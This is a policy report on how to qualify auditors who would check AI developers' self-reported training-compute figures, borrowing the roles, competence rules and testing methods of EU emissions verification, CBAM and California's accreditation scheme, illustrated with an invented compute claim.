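# Qualifying AI compute auditors: competence rules and activity scopes borrowed from emissions verification

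## What emissions verifiers do and what a compute auditor would check

An emissions trading system puts a price on greenhouse gases. A government caps what a group of industries may emit, issues allowances up to that cap, and makes each company hand in one allowance for every tonne it emitted. Companies write their own emissions reports, and because allowances are traded, every tonne they report costs them money. The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has run since 2005 and covers power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies. An outside organisation, the verifier, must check each report, and a national body must have found that verifier competent for the kind of industry concerned.

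Some AI laws now impose duties based on another self-reported number, the amount of computation a developer used to train a model. An outsider cannot determine that number from the finished model, so someone would have to check the developer's records. The rules for emissions verifiers show one way to decide who is qualified to do that.

### From monitoring plan to public authority

A company in the EU ETS starts with a monitoring plan, which sets out the meters it will read, the calculation factors it will apply to the fuel it burns, and the procedures for turning readings into an emissions total. The competent authority, the public body that runs the system in that country, must approve the plan before the monitoring period starts. The company then monitors its emissions for a calendar year and writes an annual report. An accredited verifier checks the report, the company submits it by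 31 March, and the company surrenders its allowances by 30 September. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes this cycle for industrial sites and airlines. A company that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each uncovered tonne, a sum that rises with inflation, and its name is published.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018) sets the rules for verification. The verifier checks whether the company followed its approved plan and whether its figures are right. It need not decide how a cement works, for example, should measure its emissions, because the authority settled that when it approved the plan. The Commission explains in the recitals that this is meant to keep the verifier's role separate from the authority's. But a verifier that finds a breach of the EU's monitoring rules must report it, even if the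 authority approved the plan.

Before signing a contract, the verifier must judge how risky the job is, how long it will take, whether it falls within the verifier's accreditation, and whether the verifier has people who can handle this particular company. Once engaged, it studies the site and its data systems to work out where a serious error could enter the total and whether the company's own controls would catch it. It uses this analysis to decide how many records to sample and which controls to test. It then does the slow work of tracing figures from their primary source, such as a fuel meter, through each system and spreadsheet to the reported total, and looks for outliers, gaps and trends that make no sense. The verifier normally also visits the site to look at the meters, check what lies inside the installation's boundary and interview staff. An installation that emits more than 25,000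 tonnes a year needs the authority's approval to skip the visit.

At the end, the verifier gives the company an opinion and a list of findings. The opinion has to give reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance that the report is free from material misstatement. An error can be material because it exceeds a set quantitative level, alone or together with other errors, or because it could change how the authority treats the report, however small the error is. This second test will matter for compute. The company has to correct the errors that the verifier finds, and the verifier lists any that remain. If the verifier cannot pass the report as satisfactory, the authority estimates the emissions conservatively, so a company should not expect to lower its bill by keeping uncheckable records.

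The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2022), a non-binding guide for companies, states that the company chooses and pays its verifier, which is an obvious weakness. The regulation itself requires verifiers to be independent and to apply professional scepticism, and the person leading the audit must take a three-year break from an installation after five consecutive years there. These measures limit the commercial tie without removing it, so much depends on the national body that oversees the verifiers.

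Some emissions reports do not need a verifier. An airline that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year can submit a report that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, generates automatically. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) has a similar rule for aviation's climate effects other than CO2. If an approved software tool fills in the report and the airline has not touched the inputs, the report counts as verified. In both cases, the airline does not calculate the figures itself. Compute figures currently come from the developer, so someone has to check them, but a similar exemption would be worth considering if accelerators could one day log their arithmetic in a form that developers cannot alter.

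### Accreditation and competence

A verifier in the EU ETS is in practice always an organisation. The regulation allows countries to certify individuals instead, but when the European Commission issued its guide in March 2022, no member state had set up a scheme to do so. People in the organisation hold different roles, such as the lead auditor, who directs the team. The organisation's accreditation covers only listed kinds of industrial activity.

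Accreditation is a formal finding by a national accreditation body that the verifier meets both the regulation and the relevant technical standards, chiefly EN ISO 14065, the standard for organisations that verify greenhouse gas statements. The body's assessors examine the verifier's management system and procedures and visit its offices. They also watch its staff work on real site visits, without dealing with the company under audit. A certificate lasts at most five years. The body checks the verifier every year in between, and it can suspend the accreditation, withdraw it or reduce the list of activities it covers. It also publishes every verifier's accreditation status, so that companies can check it before hiring one. Other member states must accept the certificate if the accreditation body has passed a review by its peers.

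The accreditation body judges the verifier but does not approve individual emissions reports. The verifier judges each report, and the authority decides the consequences for the company. Anyone copying this system for AI has to find someone to fill all three roles, and the accreditation body is probably the easiest to forget.

The regulation defines competence as "the ability to apply knowledge and skills to carry out an activity". Someone who can recite the monitoring rules but cannot trace a reported tonnage back to a meter reading is therefore not competent. According to the European Commission, the criteria for judging a verifier's competence should be verifiable, objective, transparent and the same in every member state. The accreditation body assesses the verifier's competence in general, and the verifier must assess its own staff's competence again before taking on each client.

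The 2025 amendment gave verifiers new kinds of report to check but did not change the definitions of verifier, accreditation and competence. The underlying directive may still change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would revise the trading system, and the EU institutions aim to agree on the revision in the first quarter of 2027. Anyone borrowing article numbers should recheck them after that.

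### Training compute

To train an AI model, a developer runs a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model. FLOP/s is the number of operations performed per second. The trade press often writes "FLOPS" for both the total and the rate, so an auditor could mistake one for the other.

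Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for it, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Manufacturers usually state more than one peak rate for each chip, because a chip works faster on less precise numbers. Some data sheets also give a "sparse" peak, which holds only when the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros. The "dense" peak assumes no skipping.

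No real training run reaches the peak performance of its chips, because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and stand idle when something breaks. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. It is less certain than a count of chips, since somebody has to measure or estimate it, and two engineers can define it differently.

Many installations calculate their CO2 emissions by multiplying the fuel they burn by a factor, instead of measuring the CO2 leaving the chimney. An AI developer can likewise calculate its total training compute from the number of chips, their running time, their peak rate and their utilisation. It can also estimate the total from the model's number of parameters and the amount of training data, which largely determine how much arithmetic the training needs. For language models, the data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.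 If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the estimate should count only those active parameters.

### Where the law uses the figure

The EU's AI Act presumes, unless shown otherwise, that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as consolidated at 27 July 2026). Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The Commission explains elsewhere that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include training compute (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The Commission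 must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, so qualification rules for auditors should not include 10^25 as a fixed number.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one) whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and Article 51 does not mention them. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law also covers developers who have started training such a model and intend to use that much computing power but have not used it yet. In those cases, the logs cover only the computing power used so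 far, and the rest of the total is planned use.

Neither provision names anyone to verify the figure. The transparency report that SB 53 requires covers matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not include training compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. In doing so, it must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

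No one can be accredited under the emissions regulation to verify a compute total, because that accreditation covers only reports under the emissions trading directive. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registration becomes mandatory in January 2029 under the original timetable, parts of which the governor has moved forward. But those laws concern audits of the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law, and it is far from clear that checking a compute total would count as such an audit. An accreditation body may have accredited a firm for compute checks under a private scheme. This report does not claim to be the first to use emissions verification as a model, since others may have published the same idea.

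### An invented claim

The compute verifier and the claim it has to check are both hypothetical. Suppose a developer reports the following for one finished training run.

| Item | Reported value | Where an auditor might look |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer's own calculation |
| Accelerators | 10,000 | Inventories, purchase or rental records |
| Duration | 90 days | Logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips |
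| Dense peak per chip | 10^15 FLOP/s | The manufacturer's data sheet |
| Utilisation | 40% | Training logs and the developer's definition |
| Active parameters | 260 billion | The model's configuration files |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens | Records of the data fed to the model |

The verifier would give its opinion on the first row, and its auditors would use the other rows to reach that opinion. The hardware and model figures come from largely different records, so an honest mistake in one set will often not appear in the other. A developer that wanted to deceive the auditors would have to falsify both sets consistently.

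Unlike the emissions system, neither Article 51 nor SB 53 provides for an authority to approve the developer's counting method before the run starts. The Commission has published guidelines on the duties for general-purpose models, but general guidance is not an approved plan for one developer's data centers. A compute auditor would therefore have to judge the method as well as its application, including whether an abandoned first attempt or a later round of fine-tuning belongs in the total. This is more than emissions verifiers have to do, which is a reason to set higher competence criteria for compute auditors.

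The thresholds also change which errors matter. In emissions trading each tonne has a price, so understating emissions by a few percent saves money at a plant of any size. With a compute threshold, an understatement matters only if it moves the reported figure across the line. The invented developer's figure is above the EU's threshold and below California's, and a small error in utilisation would not move it across either one. Leaving out a whole phase of training might well do so. Under the emissions definition that omission would be material, because it could change how the authority treats the developer, and a competent compute auditor would look for it first.

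## Dividing the work between lead auditor, technical expert and independent reviewer

An omitted phase of training leaves traces in contracts and job logs, and an experienced auditor knows how to look for them. A misleading utilisation figure is harder to catch, and probably only someone who has worked on large training runs will notice it. Few people have both kinds of experience, so a compute verifier would need a team and rules about who decides what. Emissions verifiers already work under such rules, in Articles 37 to 40 of the EU's verification regulation.

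The division of work in those rules did not change between the original 2018 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 1 January 2025. The amendments added new kinds of client and report. A drafter should quote from the later consolidation of 22 June 2025. The United Kingdom has its own version of the regulation, which is easy to use by mistake.

The European Commission's guidance note on competence describes the daily work in more detail. It was written in 2012 under an earlier regulation and is not binding, but its description of the roles still fits the current articles.

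### The lead auditor

The lead auditor directs and supervises the team, and is responsible for carrying out the verification and reporting on it. According to the guidance note, this means studying the company, analysing the risks, writing the verification and sampling plans, assigning tasks to each team member and conducting the site visit. The lead auditor also decides whether the team lacks a skill and whether an expert should join the site visit. Other auditors can trace the data, compile the file and even write the report, but the lead auditor makes all the decisions in the risk analysis and the final decision on the plan.

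Article 38 sets four requirements for every auditor:

- knowledge of the emissions rules, standards and guidance
- knowledge and experience of auditing data, which includes sampling, analysing risks, assessing IT systems and judging whether an error is material
- the ability to carry out the verification work itself
- knowledge and experience of monitoring and reporting in the industry concerned

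A lead auditor must meet all four and must also have shown the ability to lead a team and take responsibility for a verification. The lead auditor at a cement works therefore has to know something about cement, because management skill and a capable team are not enough to qualify. The European Commission also expects lead auditors to challenge their own team's findings and to understand how much checking reasonable assurance requires.

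In emissions verification, the lead auditor cannot issue the opinion until an independent reviewer has seen it. Only the lead auditor must take a three-year break from an installation. Technical experts and reviewers have no such limit, although the verifier may not use anyone, on staff or under contract, who has an actual or potential conflict of interest. This break rule looks too narrow for compute audits, because few people understand large training runs and a good share of them have probably worked for one of the developers. The technical expert may therefore be closer to the client than the lead auditor is, so a rotation rule for compute should cover both.

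### The technical expert

A technical expert supplies detailed knowledge of one subject. The guidance note's examples include industrial processes, IT, calibration equipment and languages. The expert has to be competent in that subject and have a "sufficient understanding" of the first three requirements for auditors, which the European Commission explains is less than full competence. A specialist in gas meters, for example, does not need to be able to run a verification but should understand why the auditor is asking.

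Experts carry out specified tasks "under the direction and full responsibility" of the lead auditor. The lead auditor decides what the expert will do and for how long. An expert who finds a problem reports it to the lead auditor, who decides whether to follow it up.

This arrangement keeps one person accountable for the work. It also lets a verifier hire a specialist for two days without that specialist having to qualify as an auditor. However, the person who understands a problem best may have no say in the opinion. Articles 37 to 40 do not give the expert a right to record a disagreement or raise it with the independent reviewer. Yet the verification report must name any expert who took part, so experts' reputations are tied to an opinion they could not control.

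A compute rule could improve on this with little extra work. The expert would give advice in writing, the verifier would keep it unedited in the file, and a lead auditor who did not follow it would have to record why. The reviewer would then see any disagreement without searching for it.

### Knowing the client's technology, and teams of one

Article 37 also requires the team to include at least one person with the technical competence to assess monitoring and reporting for the client's specific activities. That person can be the lead auditor, another auditor or, as the article is worded, apparently a technical expert. The European Commission's reason is that a team that does not understand the client's operations cannot tell whether the data are right.

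The guidance note gives examples for each industry. Cement makers can calculate the emissions from making clinker, the main ingredient of cement, either from the carbonate in the raw material or from the amount of clinker produced, and the team is expected to know both methods. A developer can calculate compute in much the same way, either from the inputs (chips and hours) or from the product (parameters and tokens). Someone on a compute team would need to understand both methods, as well as the kind of model and hardware in question.

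A verification team can consist of one person. That person must meet the requirements for both an auditor and a lead auditor, understand the client's technology, and speak the language the verification requires. Somebody else must still do the independent review, so even the smallest job takes two people. A one-person team is cheap, and at a small plant that burns a single fuel it probably works almost as well as a larger team. But nobody else questions the auditor's reading of the evidence until the work is finished.

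Compute audits have no obvious equivalent of the small plant that one person can verify. A developer's total compute matters only when it is near or above a legal threshold, and a run of that size uses thousands of chips for months and leaves records in several systems. A compute rule could therefore omit the one-person team with very little loss.

### The independent reviewer

The regulation does not define the independent reviewer, but Articles 25, 37 and 39 together describe the role. Before the verifier issues the report, the reviewer examines the draft and the team's complete file to check that the team followed its procedures, used due care and judgement, and gathered enough evidence for reasonable assurance. The reviewer may not belong to the team or have done any of the work under review. If something happens after the review that may change the report, the reviewer must examine that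 too.

Reviewers need the full competence of a lead auditor. They must also be able to notice missing information, challenge contradictions and follow a figure back through the file. If a reviewer lacks the competence to assess a particular issue, the verifier must bring in a technical expert, who works under the reviewer's direction. The verification team must also include technical experts if the verifier's pre-contract assessment and its later analysis of the client show a need for them.

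The regulation addresses only indirectly whether the independent reviewer can stop a bad report. A person authorised by the verifier signs the report "based upon the conclusions of the independent reviewer" and the evidence on file. Under the European Commission's guidance note, the reviewer must have the authority to reject the draft and the file as unsound. The verifier must also appoint another reviewer if anyone threatens that authority or if the reviewer loses objectivity in dealing with the lead auditor. Since the guidance is not binding, a rule for AI compute audits should include the power to reject in its own text.

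The verifier may not outsource the independent review to another organisation. It may contract individuals for verification work if it takes full responsibility for their work and they sign an agreement to follow its procedures. This appears to let a small firm contract an outside reviewer, which would help in a new field where few firms employ two people with the competence of a lead auditor.

Paying for a second senior person as reviewer helps protect against a team that has persuaded itself of an unsound conclusion, but it helps less with a gap the team never noticed. The reviewer works mainly from the file, and the lead auditor is responsible for having it ready and helps the reviewer through it. If nobody recorded that a second data center exists, the reviewer will have trouble noticing the omission.

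### The carbon border levy's version

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) puts a price on the emissions from making certain imported goods, such as cement and steel. When importers use actual emissions data instead of default values, a verifier must check that data. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) sets the rules for accrediting these verifiers. Most of its text comes from the emissions trading rules, so the differences between the two are easy to see.

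| | Emissions trading | CBAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | An auditor's competence, plus demonstrated ability to lead a team | An auditor's competence, plus English |
| Independent reviewer | A lead auditor's competence | An auditor's competence, plus English |
| Who directs a technical expert | The lead auditor or the reviewer | The auditors on the team or the reviewer |
| Who must know the client's technology | At least one person on the team | At least one auditor on the team |
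| One-person team | Expressly allowed | No express rule |

CBAM lowers the standard for reviewers from that of a lead auditor to that of an auditor, but it also lowers the standard for lead auditors. A CBAM lead auditor needs only an ordinary auditor's competence and English. The reviewer needs both too, so the reviewer's stated qualifications are still at least equal to the lead auditor's. However, CBAM no longer requires either of them to have shown that they can run a verification.

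The European Commission does not explain this choice in the recitals, though it says there that it wants to limit the administrative burden. In connection with a different rule, it also says it wants to attract more applicants and reduce costs for verifiers outside the EU. The emphasis on English is understandable because the factories may be anywhere in the world.

Lower entry requirements make reviewers cheaper and easier to find, but reviewers may then defer to the people whose work they check. A reviewer who has never led a verification can spot a missing invoice, but may hesitate to tell an experienced colleague that the whole plan was wrong. The emissions trading rule protects better against this, but it requires a second person who meets the lead auditor standard on every job.

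CBAM's rule on experts seems worse than the original because, if an expert works under the "full responsibility" of several auditors, it is unclear who must answer for bad advice. Its rule on technical knowledge is stricter and probably better. An auditor must understand the client's technology, so a verifier cannot meet the requirement by bringing in a specialist who visits briefly and takes no part in weighing the evidence.

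Compute audits could sensibly combine the emissions trading standard for reviewers, a single person in charge of each expert, and CBAM's rule that an auditor must know the technology. The reviewer standard may be impossible to meet at the start, when nobody has yet led a compute audit. A CBAM-style standard for reviewers would then be defensible, provided it has an end date.

### A lead auditor who cannot judge the expert

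All these rules make the lead auditor responsible for the expert's work, whether or not the lead auditor understands it. In emissions trading, requiring industry knowledge limits this problem, but someone who knows cement well may still know little about the statistics of a gas analyser.

The guidance note illustrates the difficulty with the example of interpreters. A team in which nobody speaks the local language may hire an interpreter, but it cannot check the interpreting. The European Commission treats this as a risk that the verifier accepts on the basis of its risk analysis. The verifier stays responsible for the quality of the translation and must make sure that it is properly certified. This works tolerably well for languages, because there are many translators and recognised qualifications for them, but there is no comparable certificate for people who judge the utilisation of a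 training run.

Financial auditors have the same problem when they rely on someone else to value a mine or estimate a company's pension liabilities. The international auditing standard on the subject, ISA 620, leaves the auditor solely responsible for the opinion and sets out a procedure for relying on the expert:

1. The auditor evaluates whether the expert is competent and objective.
2. The auditor learns enough about the expert's field to define the task and evaluate the result.
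3. The two agree on the nature and scope of the work, in writing where appropriate.
4. The auditor checks whether the expert's conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether the main assumptions and methods make sense, and whether any important source data are complete and accurate.
5. If the work is not good enough, the auditor agrees on further work with the expert or carries out other checks.

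ISSA 5000, a 2024 standard for assurance on sustainability reports, takes a similar approach to experts. It also calls for the person leading the engagement to know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion.

This procedure is much better than trusting the expert, but it can fail on the invented claim. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. A utilisation figure can include these repeated operations or leave them out. Suppose the developer's 40% leaves them out, but the legal definition counts every operation the chips perform. The expert, who is used to figures of this kind, tells the lead auditor that 40% is reasonable.

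The lead auditor then makes the checks that ISA 620 requires. The expert is well qualified and has no ties to the developer, and the source data are accurate. The expert's conclusion fits the other evidence, because the estimate from parameters and tokens is also about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the usual form of that estimate leaves out the repeated operations too. If the software recalculated as much as it could, the true total would be about a third higher, and comparing the two estimates would not reveal the error.

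The lead auditor could have caught this by asking the expert what the 40% leaves out, but only someone who knows that utilisation has more than one definition would think to ask. This is a good reason to keep requiring lead auditors to have technical knowledge, even though dropping the requirement would be the quickest way to find enough of them.

The opposite solution, putting an engineer in charge, removes that blind spot but may introduce others, since an engineer without audit experience is less likely to ask whether an exported log is complete or who could have edited it. Article 38 requires the same person to have both audit and technical knowledge. The rules for compute auditors should do the same, with training for candidates from either background.

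The expert should also state in writing what each figure includes and excludes, in terms the lead auditor can compare with the legal definition. Any expert the reviewer consults should be someone who did not advise the team. Article 25 bars reviewers from reviewing their own work, but neither it nor Article 40 expressly stops them from consulting the team's expert, who could not give an independent second opinion. Requiring a second expert for every question would be expensive in a small field. It would be enough to require one for questions whose answer could change the audit opinion.

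### Who does what on the invented claim

The table applies the emissions trading roles, with the changes suggested above, to the developer's claim of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Step | Who does it | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The compute verifier, before signing | Checks its accreditation, available staff, conflicts of interest and the time needed |
| 2 | Lead auditor | Decides which runs, sites and later phases belong in the total, and where a serious error could enter |
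| 3 | Lead auditor | Writes the plan, assigns the tasks and puts written questions to the expert |
| 4 | Compute auditors | Trace chips, days, parameters and tokens to the original records |
| 5 | Technical expert | Examines the peak rate, the definition of utilisation and the count of active parameters, and advises in writing |
| 6 | Compute auditors | Recalculate the total in both ways and list the differences |
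| 7 | Lead auditor | Evaluates the expert's advice, judges whether any errors are material and settles the draft opinion |
| 8 | Independent reviewer | Follows the main figures back through the file, consults a second expert if necessary, and accepts or rejects the draft |
| 9 | An authorised person | Signs the report on the basis of the review |

The lead auditor should catch the missing phase in step 2. Suppose the developer's contracts show that it rented a second data center, which the claim does not mention. The developer used it after the main run for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it further on the scored results. Even a careful check of the original 10,000 chips would not have found this phase. If it took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total is 10.3 × 10^25, which is above California's threshold of 10^26.

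In step 4, a compute auditor should notice if the developer has reported the planned training run instead of the actual one. For example, a developer might plan for 90 days and 20 trillion tokens, extend the run to 108 days and 24 trillion tokens, and never update the report. Both methods of calculation would give 3.1 × 10^25 with the planned figures and about 3.7 × 10^25 with the actual ones, so comparing the methods would not reveal the error. But the auditor can find the actual end date in the job log.

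The technical expert's job is to catch the repeated operations. The expert can do this only if the lead auditor asks in step 3 what the utilisation figure covers, as well as whether 40% is plausible.

The independent reviewer should catch errors in reasoning. Suppose a draft opinion relies on the close agreement between the hardware estimate and the model estimate. The reviewer traces the 40% utilisation figure through the file and finds that nobody measured it. The developer calculated the run's total compute from the parameters and tokens, then divided it by what the chips could have done at their peak. The two estimates had to agree because the hardware estimate was derived from the model estimate. The reviewer should reject the draft and ask the team for evidence of utilisation that does not depend on the model figures, such as readings from the chips' performance counters.

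## Writing competence criteria and testing people against them

An independent reviewer can reject a circular utilisation figure only if they can recognise one, so someone has to choose reviewers who can. In the EU ETS, the verifier chooses its own staff, and the accreditation body checks how it selects and tests them instead of approving each person. EU law sets no examination for emissions auditors. In California, a public body examines people directly. A compute rule could use either approach or combine them.

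### The verifier's own process

Article 36 of the verification regulation requires each verifier to have a competence process covering everyone who works on verifications. Better Regulation, a legal database, reproduces the text in force from January 2025 as *Article 36 Continued competence process*. The process starts with general competence criteria, which set out in writing the knowledge and skills that all of these people need. The European Commission's *Akrediteerimis- ja tõendamismäärus* (2025), an Estonian translation of its explanatory guidance, includes people who prepare quotations and plan the work. That seems right, because someone who quotes three days for a ten-day job harms the audit by leaving too little time for it.

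The verifier then writes specific criteria for each role and for each activity in its scope of accreditation. An auditor approved for cement is therefore not approved for aviation until the verifier has evaluated them against the aviation criteria. The European Commission also expects the criteria to reflect the countries where the verifier works. It holds verifiers that check only small, simple installations to the same requirements as those that check complex ones.

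Next, the verifier evaluates each person against both sets of criteria. It must also provide continuing training, regularly monitor everyone's performance, and record the results. If someone falls short on a task, the verifier must arrange more training or supervised work and monitor that person until they meet the criteria. An annex published by the Council of the European Union sets the same rule on monitoring for the EU's carbon border levy. The verifier must also review the process regularly, in case the criteria were wrong or have gone out of date.

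Testing people's competence depends mostly on how well the verifier writes the criteria. The European Commission's 2012 guidance note on competence has an annex of examples for each industry, under headings about "knowledge and understanding". Most of them are hard to test, since a candidate can always claim to understand something. A much better example, from aviation, is the ability to identify whether an airline's system calculates flight distances using WGS 84, the standard model of the Earth's shape that GPS uses. An evaluator can show a candidate two systems, one of which uses the wrong model, and see whether the candidate picks it out. Criteria for compute auditors should be testable in this way wherever possible.

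### Observation on site, yearly monitoring and restrictions

Article 36 requires verifiers to monitor their staff "regularly" and to use a "sufficiently competent" evaluator, but it doesn't say how often to monitor or what makes an evaluator competent. The national accreditation bodies have filled in these details through their association, European co-operation for Accreditation, in its *EA document for accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2022), usually known as EA-6/03. National bodies must use it when they accredit emissions verifiers, although a verifier may depart from it by showing that its own system is equivalent.

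| Matter | Rule in EA-6/03 |
|---|---|
| Before approval | A competent evaluator observes the auditor or lead auditor on site |
| Monitoring | Every year, for everyone in the verification process |
| On-site observation | At least once every three years |
| The evaluator | At least a lead auditor's competence, plus good knowledge of the verifier's evaluation process |
| Personnel records | Show each person's competence for each activity group |
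| Limits on a person's competence | The verifier should record them, with any support the person needs |

The verifier can choose how to monitor its auditors each year, depending on the task and on how badly a mistake could affect the opinion. It might review an auditor's working papers one year and accompany the auditor to a site the next. The evaluator may be one of the verifier's own employees, which keeps costs down. But the verifier earns money from the auditors it approves, so someone outside the firm must also check the evaluations. In emissions trading, the accreditation body does this, partly through witness audits.

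EA-6/03 is slightly inconsistent about whether technical experts must be observed. Its approval rule, like Article 36, requires on-site observation only for auditors and lead auditors, but its monitoring rule also includes experts in the initial observation. Neither rule mentions independent reviewers, presumably because they work from the file. A compute rule should settle whether experts and reviewers must be observed. It could require an evaluator to watch each person do the task the verifier will use them for, wherever that happens. This may be a meeting where the developer's engineers extract the job logs for a compute auditor, or the review of a complete file for a reviewer.

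A compute rule should copy the recorded restrictions and make them compulsory instead of recommended. An emissions verifier can approve an auditor for part of an activity, on condition that a technical expert helps, or for an interim stage before full approval. A compute verifier could approve a former financial auditor to trace chip counts and running times but not to judge utilisation. In a field with few fully qualified candidates, this is far better than turning such people away or approving them for everything.

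The law itself could also require yearly monitoring. The EU's older rules for verifying shipping emissions, reproduced in *Chapter III Requirements for verifiers* on the UK's legislation website, required verifiers to monitor all their verification staff "at least annually". An interval set in law is harder to ignore but slower to change. Nobody yet knows how quickly a compute auditor's knowledge goes out of date, so it is probably better to set the interval in a document like EA-6/03.

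But such documents do go out of date. European co-operation for Accreditation's *List of EA publications and international documents* (2025), dated 7 October, still lists the June 2022 revision of EA-6/03 as current. According to that revision's foreword, another was due within the year to align the document with newer ISO standards. The 2022 text still follows the clause numbers of a 2013 standard. UKAS, the British accreditation body, lists the same revision in *Validation and Verification accreditation*, alongside a 2024 international document on applying the 2020 edition of ISO 14065.

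The 2012 guidance note on competence has a similar problem, because its article numbers are one lower than today's (its Article 35 is now Article 36). The November 2025 guidance still refers readers to this note for the detailed requirements. The European Commission (2022) re-issued a companion note on verification reports in January 2022 and may have re-issued the competence note too, so a drafter should use the copy on the Commission's website.

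### Why a strong CV does not prove competence

EA-6/03 treats experience, qualifications and training as possible ways of becoming competent and as useful entry requirements, but not as proof of competence by themselves, because the regulation defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills. A verifier cannot tell from a certificate of attendance or ten years in a job whether someone would notice that a log is missing six days.

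Passing an examination is better evidence of competence than holding a diploma, but the European Commission treats it as evidence of knowledge only. In the 2012 note, the Commission therefore tells verifiers to use several methods, such as testing, observation, mentoring and a review of past work. Diplomas alone are not enough, because the verifier's records must show how each person demonstrated competence to a competent evaluator.

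Someone can look excellent on paper and still lack the skills to audit AI compute. An engineer may have spent five years improving a model's architecture without ever looking at the system that assigns jobs to chips. A financial auditor may have tested hundreds of databases and still accept a total labelled as chip-hours that actually counts server-hours.

There is still a case for paper requirements such as degrees. An outsider can check a degree in minutes, and two verifiers will reach the same answer about it. An evaluator's judgement is harder to compare between firms and easier to relax when the firm is short of staff. Entry requirements also save the cost of testing people who have no chance of passing. They are best used as in EA-6/03, where candidates must meet them before taking the test but get no credit for them in the result.

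### California's examination and two ISO standards

California relies more on requirements that an outsider can check. Under section 95132 of the state's greenhouse gas reporting regulation, the California Air Resources Board accredits individuals as well as firms. An applicant needs a relevant degree or equivalent experience, and at least two years of relevant full-time work. The applicant must then take a board-approved training course and score more than 70% on its final examination. Someone who fails may retake the examination once before having to repeat the course.

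A team leader needs either a record of supervised verifications or several years in charge of emissions inventories or audits. California also accredits sector specialists for electricity transactions, oil and gas systems, and industrial process emissions. These specialists must have professional experience in their sector and take further training and another examination. A team verifying a client in one of these sectors must include a specialist in that sector.

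California's common examination gives every firm the same minimum standard, which a firm cannot lower to fill a vacancy. But a written examination tests what people know more easily than how they handle messy records. The EU requires someone to watch the auditor work, though two firms may have quite different ideas of what is good enough. A compute rule could reasonably combine California's examination with the EU's on-site observation, since neither replaces the other.

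ISO 14066 describes the knowledge and skills that a team as a whole needs to verify greenhouse gas statements, and the 2023 edition extends this to other environmental information. It does not belong to any one emissions programme and contains no examination. Accreditation bodies can build it into their own rules, as the Czech body, Český institut pro akreditaci, did in *Změnový list 06/25 k MPA 40-02-24* (2025), a change notice to its rules for verifiers. For compute, ISO 14066 is useful mainly as a checklist for the parts common to any data audit, and somebody would still have to write the technical criteria and the tests.

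ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, including the competence of their auditors, who need to know about AI as well as auditing. These auditors use another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to judge whether an organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities and controls for its AI work. But a developer could have an excellent management system and still report the wrong compute total. European co-operation for Accreditation makes the same distinction for emissions, describing verification as a technical audit that is closer to auditing data than to auditing management systems. A qualification under ISO/IEC 42006 could therefore count towards the entry requirements for compute auditors, but it should not exempt anyone from the test.

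### Whether trained auditors find more

All of these schemes assume that better-qualified auditors find more problems. The best-known evidence comes from factory inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one company carried out at suppliers' factories in many countries. The auditors checked labour conditions against codes of conduct, and the study compared the number of violations in each report with the characteristics of the audit team.

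Teams with less training or less experience reported fewer violations. Teams also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the same factory before. A rule that only counts years of experience would therefore mix the apparent benefit of auditing experience with the apparent harm of familiarity with the client. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

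This study supports requiring training, with some reservations. The company did not assign auditors to factories at random, so it may have sent its best-trained people to the worst sites, and statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. The study also counted reported violations, and nobody knew the true number at each factory, so some of the extra findings may have been trivial or mistaken. Finally, labour auditors rely heavily on interviews and workplace observation, whereas compute auditors would mostly work from electronic records. The direction of the result probably carries over to compute auditing, but the size of the effect does not, and the study gives no basis for requiring, say, forty hours of training instead of twenty.

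A competence test for compute auditors is worth having, but it would not detect whether an auditor has reasons to report falsely. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with the pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator's scheme assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked without raising their qualifications, so many of them evidently already knew how to take a correct reading and had reasons not to report it.

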